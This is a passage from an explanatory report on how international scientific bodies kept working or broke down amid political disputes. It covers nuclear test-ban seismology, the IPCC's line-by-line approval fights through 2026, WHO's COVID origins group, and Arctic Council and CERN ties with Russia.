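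In August and September 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own site while the other's scientists measured it nearby with their own equipment. NORSAR's estimate for the Soviet explosion was consistent with the limit. Ringdal and colleagues write that the two governments stopped arguing about explosion sizes afterwards. They may overstate the importance of their own method, since better relations also made the accusation less useful. Still, the experiment gave both sides close-range measurements of an explosion at the disputed site, which the delegations of 1959 had lacked.

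### Why it lasted, and what it had to wait for

The group's leaders have given several reasons for its success. Governments gave it long mandates and let it choose its own leaders and run its own work. Research institutes in many countries paid for stations, software and staff, so the formal sessions in Geneva were a small part of the effort. Its place in the disarmament conference connected it to diplomats, who received its reports and could use them. Ringdal and colleagues also credit the trust that members built over the years.

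These explanations come from insiders and can't be tested by experiment, but they fit the contrast with 1958–1959. An expert in the later group could admit that a method had failed without endangering a treaty, because there was no treaty yet. The group could also test its ideas before governments depended on them. Other conditions had less to do with the group's design. Norway and Sweden were willing to provide leadership for 20 years, and American money paid for much of the observatory work at NORSAR and for the final test.

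The group could not make governments want a ban. Treaty negotiations began in 1994, 18 years after its first session. By then the Soviet Union had broken up and both Russia and the United States had stopped testing. In 1991 the group's members acknowledged that they had not addressed the most sensitive scientific question, how to tell whether a particular event was an explosion or an earthquake, although this was crucial for states checking a treaty. Leaving this to individual countries probably helped the group stay unanimous.

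When negotiations began, governments could draw on a tested design and on people who knew how to run it. Preparing the design in advance may well have saved them years. This claim is more modest than saying the scientists caused the treaty, and it is much better supported, because the treaty's seismic network closely resembles the one they had tested.

### The academies' private talks

The Geneva group could discuss stations and data but not nuclear strategy, so American and Soviet scientists returned to private meetings to discuss strategy. The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980.

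The committee met a similar group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences eight times between June 1981 and April 1986, alternating between Moscow and Washington. Gottstein (2011) reports in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* that each meeting lasted two or three days and that the groups issued no public reports or joint statements. The talks had no official status, but the American members kept their government fully informed. In June 1985 the two groups discussed weapons in space, biological weapons and the limits of the ABM Treaty.

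The academies' representatives met in Moscow in October 1983, a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. The meeting is good evidence that their contacts could survive a crisis. What those contacts achieved is much less clear, but because the committee involved also briefed Washington, it may have been most useful for explaining each government's position to the other.

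In June 1986 eleven scientists from western Europe came to Washington, and the American academy's president, Frank Press, then asked how Europe might form a matching committee. West Germany's Max Planck Society said it had no mandate to advise its government, and the Royal Society in London and the French Academy of Sciences were also evasive. Only Italy's Accademia dei Lincei moved quickly. Its vice-president, the physicist Edoardo Amaldi, arranged for a working group on the American model.

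The Lincei held the first of what became the Amaldi Conferences in Rome in June 1988. The Royal Society and the American and French academies did not take part as institutions, but some of their members came in a personal capacity. One topic was burning the material from unwanted warheads in power reactors, a suggestion Amaldi had discussed over breakfast in Moscow the year before. By 2010 there had been 18 conferences, and Gottstein, who had attended all but one, was asking whether they still served their original purpose and whether Europe might yet get its own committee.

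### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The Reagan administration opposed a complete nuclear test ban, arguing that nobody could verify one. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American scientists began recording near the Soviet site in July.

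The Soviet leadership had approved this. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986), a resolution of 9 July, declared the government's support for the scientists' agreement and put the physicist Evgenii Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team. It also ordered the party's propaganda department to publicise the project through an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The resolution came about two weeks before the Geneva group's July session, so the two decisions probably resulted from the same change of policy.

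The stations were useful propaganda for Moscow, but they also produced evidence about the background noise near the test site and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, both of which affect how small an explosion distant instruments can detect. They also set a precedent, with American scientists operating equipment within a few hundred kilometres of the main Soviet test site. In 1963 the two governments had failed to agree even on the number of unmanned stations.

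After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during nuclear explosions. The project therefore did not monitor any Soviet tests, though it showed that Moscow would accept foreign equipment on its territory. Because the private group did not have to agree to a ban first, it could move faster than the US government, but it could work only where the Soviet authorities allowed.

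### An institute that lost its American money

Scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the American and Soviet academies, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, in 1972 to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration stopped paying the American contribution, and the National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership.

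IIASA's members were scientific organisations rather than governments, so another organisation could take the vacant American seat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had sponsored Paul Doty's study group, took it and looked for funding elsewhere. American scientists could then keep working with Soviet colleagues at the institute without US government support.

IIASA scientists also developed a computer model of acid rain that estimated how each country's pollution damaged the others and what reducing that pollution would cost. European governments used the model when they negotiated a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. The model's influence is easier to trace than that of the academies' private talks, because the negotiators worked with its figures.

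### The monitoring network since 2023

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Governments built most of the monitoring network anyway. Its instruments detect seismic waves and sound in the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. By late 2021 the treaty's organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and signatories received the data whether or not they had ratified the treaty.

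This arrangement mattered in November 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russian officials said they were only matching the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep operating its stations, which it had good reason to do because the network also gives it data from American territory. The dispute therefore did much more damage to the treaty's political standing than to the flow of data.

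Accusations of secret testing have been harder for the network to resolve. In late 2025 President Donald Trump said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test "on an equal basis". In February 2026 American officials claimed that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had hidden such tests by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in a large cavity. China denied it.

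Robert Floyd, who heads the Vienna organisation, replied to the accusation against China that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The organisation later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone could not establish the cause.

The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and sometimes much smaller ones. In December 1988, two Norwegian arrays automatically detected a 200-ton Soviet test in Kazakhstan. But a seismologist might not be able to tell a decoupled explosion of that size from a small earthquake or a mining blast. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event, but no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

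## The IPCC and governments that dispute its findings, 1988–2026

The seismologists in Geneva were planning for a treaty that did not yet exist, so most governments had little reason to fight over their results. Climate research bears more directly on how much coal, oil and gas countries can keep burning, and governments have argued about it from the start. They do much of this inside the IPCC, whose 195 member governments decide what its reports cover, nominate many of the authors, and agree on each summary with them, sentence by sentence.

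### Why governments wanted some control

In 1985 an international meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria, warned that the next century could bring more warming than humans had ever experienced, and advised governments to start considering a treaty. Three international organisations then appointed a handful of scientists to follow this up. These scientists answered to no government, which made officials uneasy, particularly in Washington.

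In the Reagan administration, some officials at the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency thought a treaty might be necessary, while the Department of Energy doubted the science behind the Villach statement. A review by government-chosen experts suited both camps because the first could expect it to build support for action and the second could expect it to be slow and cautious. Eisenhower's divided advisers had accepted technical talks on nuclear testing for much the same reason. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988.

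Poorer countries had another reason to want to join the panel. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who was its first chairman, said that many governments, especially in the developing world, did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part.

### From outline to approved summary

Hundreds of unpaid scientists write the panel's reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and how to adapt to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to reduce emissions. Under the IPCC's written procedures, a working group's report goes through six stages:

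1. *Scoping.* Invited experts draft an outline, and governments approve it.
2. *Selection of authors.* Governments and observer organisations nominate people. The working group's bureau, a committee of experts whom governments have elected, chooses among them.
3. *First review.* Outside experts comment on a first draft.
4. *Second review.* Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a draft of the summary for policymakers.
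5. *Final government review.* Governments send written comments on the revised summary.
6. *Approval.* Government delegates and authors meet, usually for one or two weeks, to agree the summary.

Authors must respond in writing to every review comment, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments.

At the approval session, the chair puts each sentence of the summary on a screen and asks for objections. If a delegate wants a change, the authors say whether their chapter supports it. Harder cases go to a "huddle" in the corner of the room or to a separate contact group. Because the authors can reject wording that contradicts the evidence and delegates can refuse to approve a sentence, removing a disputed sentence is often the easiest way to reach agreement. The rules also let a dissenting government have its view recorded,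 but the panel tries hard to avoid this.

Governments approve only the summary line by line. They "accept" the much longer chapters as a whole, which means they agree that the chapters are comprehensive and balanced but do not negotiate the wording.

### Calibrated words

The authors also follow a guide to expressing uncertainty. They state their *confidence* in a finding on a five-point scale from very low to very high. This depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a fixed vocabulary of *likelihood*:

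| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

This vocabulary helps authors in a negotiation because its terms are harder to bargain over than ordinary adjectives. A delegate who wants "very likely" reduced to "likely" is asking them to change an estimate, so they can ask what evidence justifies the change. The terms are less effective with readers, who in psychological experiments have tended to take "very likely" to mean well below 90%.

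The fixed terms also make it possible to follow one finding across 30 years of reports:

| Report | What governments and authors agreed about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection was unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The evidence suggested a "discernible" influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
| 2007 | The same, but very likely |
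| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2021 | Humans had unequivocally warmed the climate |

### What approval buys and costs

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary has trouble disputing it later. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026), a news agency report, describes the adopted findings as a factual basis that all governments recognise. Negotiators can then discuss what to do without first having to settle whether the planet is warming.

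Governments can still distance themselves from a text they have approved. In October 2018 they approved a special report on warming of 1.5°C, and the US State Department announced that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. At that December's climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the other countries from formally "welcoming" the report and would agree only to "note" it. They did not dispute any particular finding, which would have contradicted their approval in October.

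Approval is slow, and delays harm countries with small delegations most. A 2025 planning session in Hangzhou, China, ended more than 30 hours late. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that attends the closed meetings, records in its *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) that many delegates from small island states and the poorest countries had left by then, so the others took the final decisions without them.

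The process may also make authors cautious, because they know that 195 governments will examine every sentence. But scientists are often cautious even without government pressure. In 2007, the authors left possible future acceleration in ice-sheet flow out of their range for sea-level rise because they did not think anyone could yet estimate it.

### Madrid, 1995

The first serious attack on the panel's integrity came after its second assessment. Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary of the physical science. Chapter 8 covered attribution, or how much of the observed warming humans had caused, and its lead author was Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both major oil exporters, wanted the summary to emphasize the uncertainties much more.

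The draft had referred to an "appreciable" human influence. After a long argument, delegates and authors settled on "discernible," a weaker word Bolin suggested, and the summary stated that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

Santer then revised the chapter in response to the discussion in Madrid and written comments from governments. The US government had asked before the meeting that authors not finalise their chapters until it was over. When the report came out in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of a "corruption of the peer-review process". He complained that more than 15 passages, including some of the most sceptical, had been changed or deleted after the reviewers had seen them. An industry lobby, the Global Climate Coalition,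 made similar accusations.

Seitz was right that the text had changed, but he had not worked on the report. About 40 scientists who had worked on it signed Santer's reply defending the revisions. The delegates who pressed hardest in Madrid wanted a weaker conclusion, which does not fit the idea that governments forced scientists to exaggerate.

The rules were partly to blame because they required authors to take comments into account without making clear what authors could change after a plenary meeting. In 1999 the panel revised its procedures and introduced review editors, which made it easier for outsiders to check how authors had handled criticism. Outsiders still had to trust authors to make the final corrections.

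### The chair loses his post, 2002

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. On 6 February 2001, shortly after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" An environmental group obtained the memo and published it in April 2002, just before the panel's next election.

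The United States declined to nominate Watson for a second term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49, with 7 for a third candidate.

ExxonMobil got the result it had asked for, but that does not show that its request made the difference. Many developing countries had their own reasons to vote for Pachauri, including wanting the panel's first chair from their part of the world. The change of chair also did not noticeably soften the panel's scientific findings. Former US vice-president Al Gore had dismissed Pachauri as the candidate of those who wanted to delay action, but under Pachauri the panel reported in 2007 that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the recent warming. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore that year. A chair represents the panel and runs its meetings but does not write the chapters, so removing one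 is an unreliable way to change a report.

### Errors and an outside review, 2010

In January 2010 the IPCC admitted a bad mistake in a chapter of its 2007 report on impacts, which claimed that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner. Large glaciers cannot melt that fast. The claim came from a report by the campaigning organisation WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. India's environment minister had challenged the claim two months earlier, citing a study that Pachauri dismissed as "voodoo science".

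Critics soon found other errors. The same report put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, when the correct figure was 26%. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong number.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It thought that the assessment process had succeeded overall, but that the panel's management had not kept up with its growth. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim, and the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The committee also found that the 2007 summary on impacts gave "high confidence" to some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be proved wrong.

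Over the next two years the panel created an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. Governments had done little to catch the mistake, because the glacier date appeared only in a chapter, which they had accepted without reviewing it line by line. Line-by-line approval protects the sentences governments care about, but the rest of the report depends on ordinary peer review.

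### The missing figures, 2014

The clearest case of governments removing accurate information came in Berlin in April 2014, when they met to approve the summary on mitigation. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing rapidly among upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and several feared that such categories would affect each country's obligations. The delegates could not agree and removed the figures.

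Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that his contact group had cut almost 75% of the text for its section. He thought some objectors had behaved reasonably from their governments' point of view, since they were protecting positions in a negotiation that would cover the same subjects.

Contributors to the report disagreed about how much the cuts mattered. In the journal *Science*, the political scientist David Victor and two colleagues argued that the cuts had removed some of the most useful information from the summary. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash and two co-authors pointed out that no way of grouping countries is neutral. Sorting them by present income, for example, draws attention away from what rich countries emitted in the past. This point is fair, but it supports showing several groupings, which the delegates in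 Berlin did not do.

The figures remained in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line, but most officials read only the short summary.

### War during an approval session, 2022

On 24 February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine while government delegates were meeting online to approve the sixth assessment's summary on impacts. Some Ukrainian delegates had to leave the meeting to take shelter. Their leader, the climate scientist Svitlana Krakovska, told the closing session that climate change and the war were both rooted in the world's dependence on fossil fuels. Oleg Anisimov, who led the Russian delegation, apologised on behalf of Russians who had been unable to prevent the war, and later said he had been expressing a personal opinion.

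The panel approved the summary on 27 February, two days late, and the next session began on schedule in March. Many Western institutions were cutting scientific ties with Russia at the time.

Several circumstances made it easier to carry on. Nobody had to travel or host a Russian delegation, and the work was nearly finished. Any member of the United Nations or the WMO can take part in the IPCC, so the delegates did not have to decide whether Russia could stay. The dispute was also not about climate science, although Krakovska had connected the two. Three years later, Ukraine condemned the invasion and its effect on the climate at the opening of the session in Hangzhou, and the panel then adopted its agenda.

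### The United States stops attending

The United States missed the Hangzhou session, its first absence in the panel's history. The government had refused its delegates permission to go, including the climate scientist Katherine Calvin, who co-chairs the working group on mitigation. NASA also ended its contract to run that group's support office and abolished Calvin's post as the agency's chief scientist, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal. The United States also missed the next session, in Lima in October 2025, and paid the panel nothing that year.

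President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 made this absence official policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the general reason that the 66 listed bodies work against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, lists the IPCC among the non-UN organisations.

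The panel has no formal resignation procedure. The IPCC replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open to every UN and WMO member, "with or without a formal announcement". A future American government could presumably return by sending a delegation. Until then, the United States has no vote on the wording of reports that other governments will use.

The IPCC has kept American scientists more easily than American funding. The US government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, but scientists could come forward through other channels, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions across the assessment's three main reports. A new alliance of universities and research institutes has raised money for their travel, as have several philanthropic foundations. Calvin was still presenting her group's work to governments in March 2026, a year after losing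 her job at NASA.

The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC, some $67 million, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. When the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, other countries made up the difference, but this time they have not given enough. The panel spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025, and staff calculated in March 2026 that its reserves would run out by the end of 2028. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to increase its own by 150%, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). If money runs short, the panel may have to hold more meetings online, which many developing countries oppose because they think online meetings are harder for them to take part in.

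### The quarrel over the timetable

Governments that stayed in the panel have posed a more serious threat to it. Since January 2024 they have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told reporters that the panel usually settles such timetables in "a matter of minutes".

The date matters because of the *global stocktake*, which reviews progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. The next one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Many European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports before then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want the reports on impacts and mitigation in 2029.

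At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
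| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under options 1 and 4, only the physical science report would be ready by then, though all three reports would be ready when ministers meet at the end of the year.

Countries that want more time argue that people in poorer countries cannot review thousands of pages so quickly, and that researchers there need time to publish work for the authors to assess. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says in the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very fast process would not be inclusive. Russia's economy ministry argues that tying the reports to UN negotiations would endanger the panel's independence. India has pointed out that the following assessment could not be ready for the 2033 stocktake in any case.

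Their opponents suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC review editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic".

Motives are hard to prove, but staff shortages, though a real problem for many governments, do not seem to be the main reason for delay. If they were, the poorest countries should be the keenest on a later date, yet the least developed countries, as a negotiating group, want the reports in 2028. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reports that the group's chair called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries. Some African governments, including Kenya's and Tanzania's, have nevertheless sided with those who want more time or more discussion, so the dispute is not simply between oil exporters and everyone else.

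The dispute has spread to other business. In Bangkok in March 2026, delegates spent much of the first day deciding whether to discuss the timetable. They could not approve the minutes of their three previous sessions because some European countries wanted the minutes to record who had said what, and Saudi Arabia and India did not. Late in the week, Canada's delegate complained that the panel had heard "basically nothing" about its scientific work.

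In Addis Ababa the governments also failed to agree on a budget, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. A second Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026) quotes him calling it a "profound disappointment". The panel would have had no approved budget after December. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes an open letter about the money and the timetable, published in early November by scientists working on the reports.

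Governments met again online and agreed in the early hours of 4 December on a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. According to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*, countries opposed to publication in 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way, the source said, when China, which had also wanted more time for the reports, joined the majority.

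The governments put off talks on the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC welcomed the outcome in a press release, which Vautard called "misleading" in a French newspaper, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

### Does approval keep governments in or weaken the reports?

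Supporters of line-by-line approval say that it keeps reluctant governments involved. Saudi Arabia has objected to the panel's wording since the 1990s, but it has stayed a member and joined in approving every summary. It has also spent three years arguing about when the reports come out, which suggests that it expects them to matter, since it would have less reason to argue if it could ignore them.

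The United States is a counterexample. It left despite having as much control over the summaries as any other government. The power to approve the summaries gives a government a reason to stay if it wants to influence the text, but little reason if it rejects the whole process.

Critics have the stronger case on mitigation. The Berlin cuts removed sound information because it was inconvenient, and a panel of scientists working alone would probably have kept it. The physical science shows much less sign of dilution. The conclusion about human influence became firmer in each assessment, even though oil exporters took part. In 2005, the science academies of 11 large countries issued a joint statement without government approval, and its conclusion about the causes of warming was no stronger than the IPCC's in 2001. This comparison is imperfect because the academies relied partly on the IPCC.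 Still, objectors seem to have the most success with material that compares countries or implies a policy, and the least where the evidence is strong and mostly concerns physics.

Governments can also intervene long before approval. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, said that in 2025 delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in working documents for the new reports, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025). In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India tried to remove an account of a workshop on climate tipping points from a progress report, but the working group's co-chair and several governments refused. An outline binds authors less tightly than an approved sentence, but a subject missing from the outline is easier to leave out later.

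Bodies that work on subjects other than climate change have copied the IPCC's procedures, and the scientific reports on AI that governments have commissioned since 2023 are partly modeled on the panel's.

The IPCC has done best on two of the four meanings of "kept working", meeting and agreeing on findings. Its members have continued to meet during a war between two of them and after their largest funder left, and they have completed six assessments. It is uncertain whether they can complete a seventh.

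The IPCC exchanges less new evidence than the seismologists did, because its reports are based mainly on published research. The exception is the part of it that writes methods and software for counting greenhouse gas emissions. Governments use these methods to report their national emissions under the UN climate treaty, so each can examine the others' figures on a common basis.

The panel's effect on governments is easiest to trace in their use of these methods and harder to isolate in their larger decisions. Its reports contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, but small island states had campaigned for that limit for years. The sixth assessment was an official source for the first global stocktake in 2023, which ended with a call to move away from fossil fuels. But governments negotiated that call themselves, and several that had approved the panel's findings opposed it throughout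 the talks.

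## Scientific ties cut and data withheld, 2020–2026

Most of the bodies described so far kept working during a dispute, but people are more likely to write about the ones that did. Three cases since 2020 went worse. China withheld evidence from a WHO group studying the origins of COVID-19, seven governments stopped working with Russia in the Arctic Council, and the physics laboratory CERN ended its agreements with Russia.

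Such failures can occur because members choose to break off contact, because the body has no right to the data it needs, or because legal and payment barriers get in the way. Better rules can help a body that lacks a right to data, but they do much less when a government has decided to stop cooperating.

### A WHO group that could only ask

In May 2020 WHO's member governments asked it to find the source of the new coronavirus. WHO and China agreed on the terms of a joint study that July, and a team of international and Chinese experts worked in China early in 2021. The team received data on 174 early cases and local records of illness and deaths. About a third of the patients whose movements were known had a link to Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold seafood and live wild animals. The team could not say where the virus came from and recommended further studies of farms, stored blood and medical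 files.

WHO then created a standing body, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), which first met in November 2021. Its task was to design a general method for investigating new diseases and apply it to COVID-19. Its 27 members came from 27 countries. Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), they served in a personal capacity and could not take instructions from any government, and WHO decided whether to publish their reports. They would evaluate all "available" findings, but the terms gave them no right to obtain any. A WHO official told reporters that the group would not organise missions to China or elsewhere, according to The Vibes' *WHO seeks experts for pandemic prevention group*.

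China had helped write the terms under which the joint team visited Wuhan in 2021. SAGO was freer to reach its own judgement but had much less access.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group's final report, describes the requests. WHO asked China for 508 genetic sequences from patients infected in January and February 2020. Researchers had uploaded the sequences to a Chinese national database, but they have not been released. WHO also asked for safety audits, staff health records and interviews at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. China refused and proposed similar investigations of laboratories in other countries.

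WHO also asked several other governments for the data behind their reports on the origin of the virus and did not get it. Germany replied that it was still preparing its report. Scientists outside the US intelligence agencies could not examine the American evidence, which would have been especially useful because the agencies disagreed. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural infection from an animal, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, and the CIA was undecided.

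Chinese scientists gave presentations to SAGO. In January 2022 they reported that 32,479 animal samples from 18 provinces had all tested negative. They did not explain how they had chosen the animals, where the farms were or how the laboratories had done the tests, so SAGO could not check the result.

Studies of stored blood had suggested that the virus was circulating in Italy and France before the outbreak in Wuhan. WHO was able to have a laboratory in Rotterdam retest the remaining samples, and the laboratory could not confirm the findings.

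The best new evidence came from China through ordinary scientific publishing, which yielded more in this instance than official letters had. Chinese investigators took swabs from stalls and drains at the Huanan market in January 2020, but the full genetic data became public only in 2023, while the investigators were preparing a paper for *Nature*. Scientists abroad analysed the data and found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in stalls where swabs had also tested positive for it. SAGO learned of the data from those scientists. WHO then published the *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*, in which SAGO's members urged researchers to put any other such data in public databases and to work with their Chinese colleagues.

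### What SAGO could conclude

SAGO considered four explanations for the origin of the virus. It found no evidence that frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan, and none that favoured deliberate engineering over natural evolution. It thought an animal source was the best supported explanation. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had seen none of the records it needed.

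The missing data also weakened the case for an animal source. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in Laos and southern China, share about 96% to 97% of its genome, too little for either to be its direct source. To find an intermediate host, scientists would need test results from the farms that supplied the market, but SAGO has received none.

China had done such work after SARS, a related disease, reappeared at the end of 2003. The authorities found infected animals in a market in Guangdong, and in 2004 they tested civets at breeding farms in 12 provinces. Researchers published the results. Tracing the animals sold in Wuhan would have been harder. Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets, so sellers had good reason not to keep records, and many animals were probably gone by the time investigators began taking samples. But these obstacles do not explain why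 China has withheld patient sequences that already exist.

The main cause was therefore a political choice. A right to the data might have made that choice harder, but SAGO had none. In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council judged that China's government was unsure where an investigation might lead and resented other countries' use of the subject to put pressure on it. This is a rival government's reading of China's motives, but it is plausible. The government would probably have opposed any rule that let outsiders inspect its laboratories. A duty to release genetic sequences from patients would have been easier to accept, and breaking it would have been more embarrassing than ignoring a letter.

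Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors of the report. A fourth, Carlos Morel, did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba remained an author but objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. WHO did not give reasons for the withdrawals, so they do not prove that any government ordered them. The Chinese member, Yungui Yang, was deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, part of a state academy, and might have found it hard to sign a report criticising his government even without orders.

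SAGO's first term ended in October 2025. Twenty-three of its 27 original members restated the report's conclusions in a more accessible form in *COVID's origins*, a comment published in *Nature* in early 2026. WHO's director-general confirmed that China had still not sent the information, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

In April 2026 WHO proposed 24 second-term members for its Scientific Advisory Group. The *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) lists a virologist from the University of Hong Kong but nobody based in mainland China or Russia. WHO did not publish the list of applicants, so it is unclear whether suitable scientists from those countries applied. Without scientists from either country, the group may agree more easily, but fewer of its members will be able to ask Chinese colleagues for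 data informally.

### The Arctic Council without Russia

The Arctic Council, founded in 1996, brings together the eight Arctic countries and organisations representing the region's Indigenous peoples. Its six working groups study matters such as pollution, wildlife and the marine environment. It had more than 130 projects before 2022, according to *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia has over half the Arctic coastline and held the council's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine.

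On 3 March 2022 Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden and the United States paused their participation in the Arctic Council. Their *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) cited sovereignty and territorial integrity as core principles and added that they still believed in the council's value. In June they resumed some projects without Russia. Russia continued its own programme and, according to Kommersant, held about 100 events with guests from countries such as China, India and Brazil.

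Norway took over the chair of the Arctic Council in May 2023 after discreet talks with Russia. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security* describes how Norwegian diplomats then used a kind of shuttle diplomacy to restart the working groups. That August, all eight countries agreed that the groups could make decisions by exchanging documents. A Wilson Center blog pointed out that this allowed the council to publish finished research and start new projects again. But the process was slow, and experts could not properly discuss difficult problems by circulating papers.

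In February 2024 the Arctic Council's eight member countries agreed to let its working groups hold official meetings by video. The same month, Russia suspended its annual voluntary payments to the council until "real work" resumed with every member taking part, according to Lincoln Daily News' *West, Russia manage limited cooperation in Arctic despite chill in ties*.

The arrangement had changed little by 2026. Vladimir Barbin, Russia's ambassador to Denmark, said in a Russian interview with RTVI, *«Они на плаву, пока мы там»*, that his country's experts were taking part by video but that contact at any higher level was practically excluded. Some people, mostly Indigenous representatives, meet in person, but ministers do not.

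This break was a political choice from the start. The seven governments had a right to data, and no law or banking rule forced them to stop. The payment problem came two years later, when Russia withheld money to press for fuller cooperation. The experts' return to meetings is well documented, but it is much less clear how much Russian data now reaches the other seven countries.

### CERN lets its agreements expire

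Russian institutes had taken part in all four large experiments at CERN's main particle collider, and in many smaller ones. They also contributed to work on accelerators and ran computing centres that supported the large experiments, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*.

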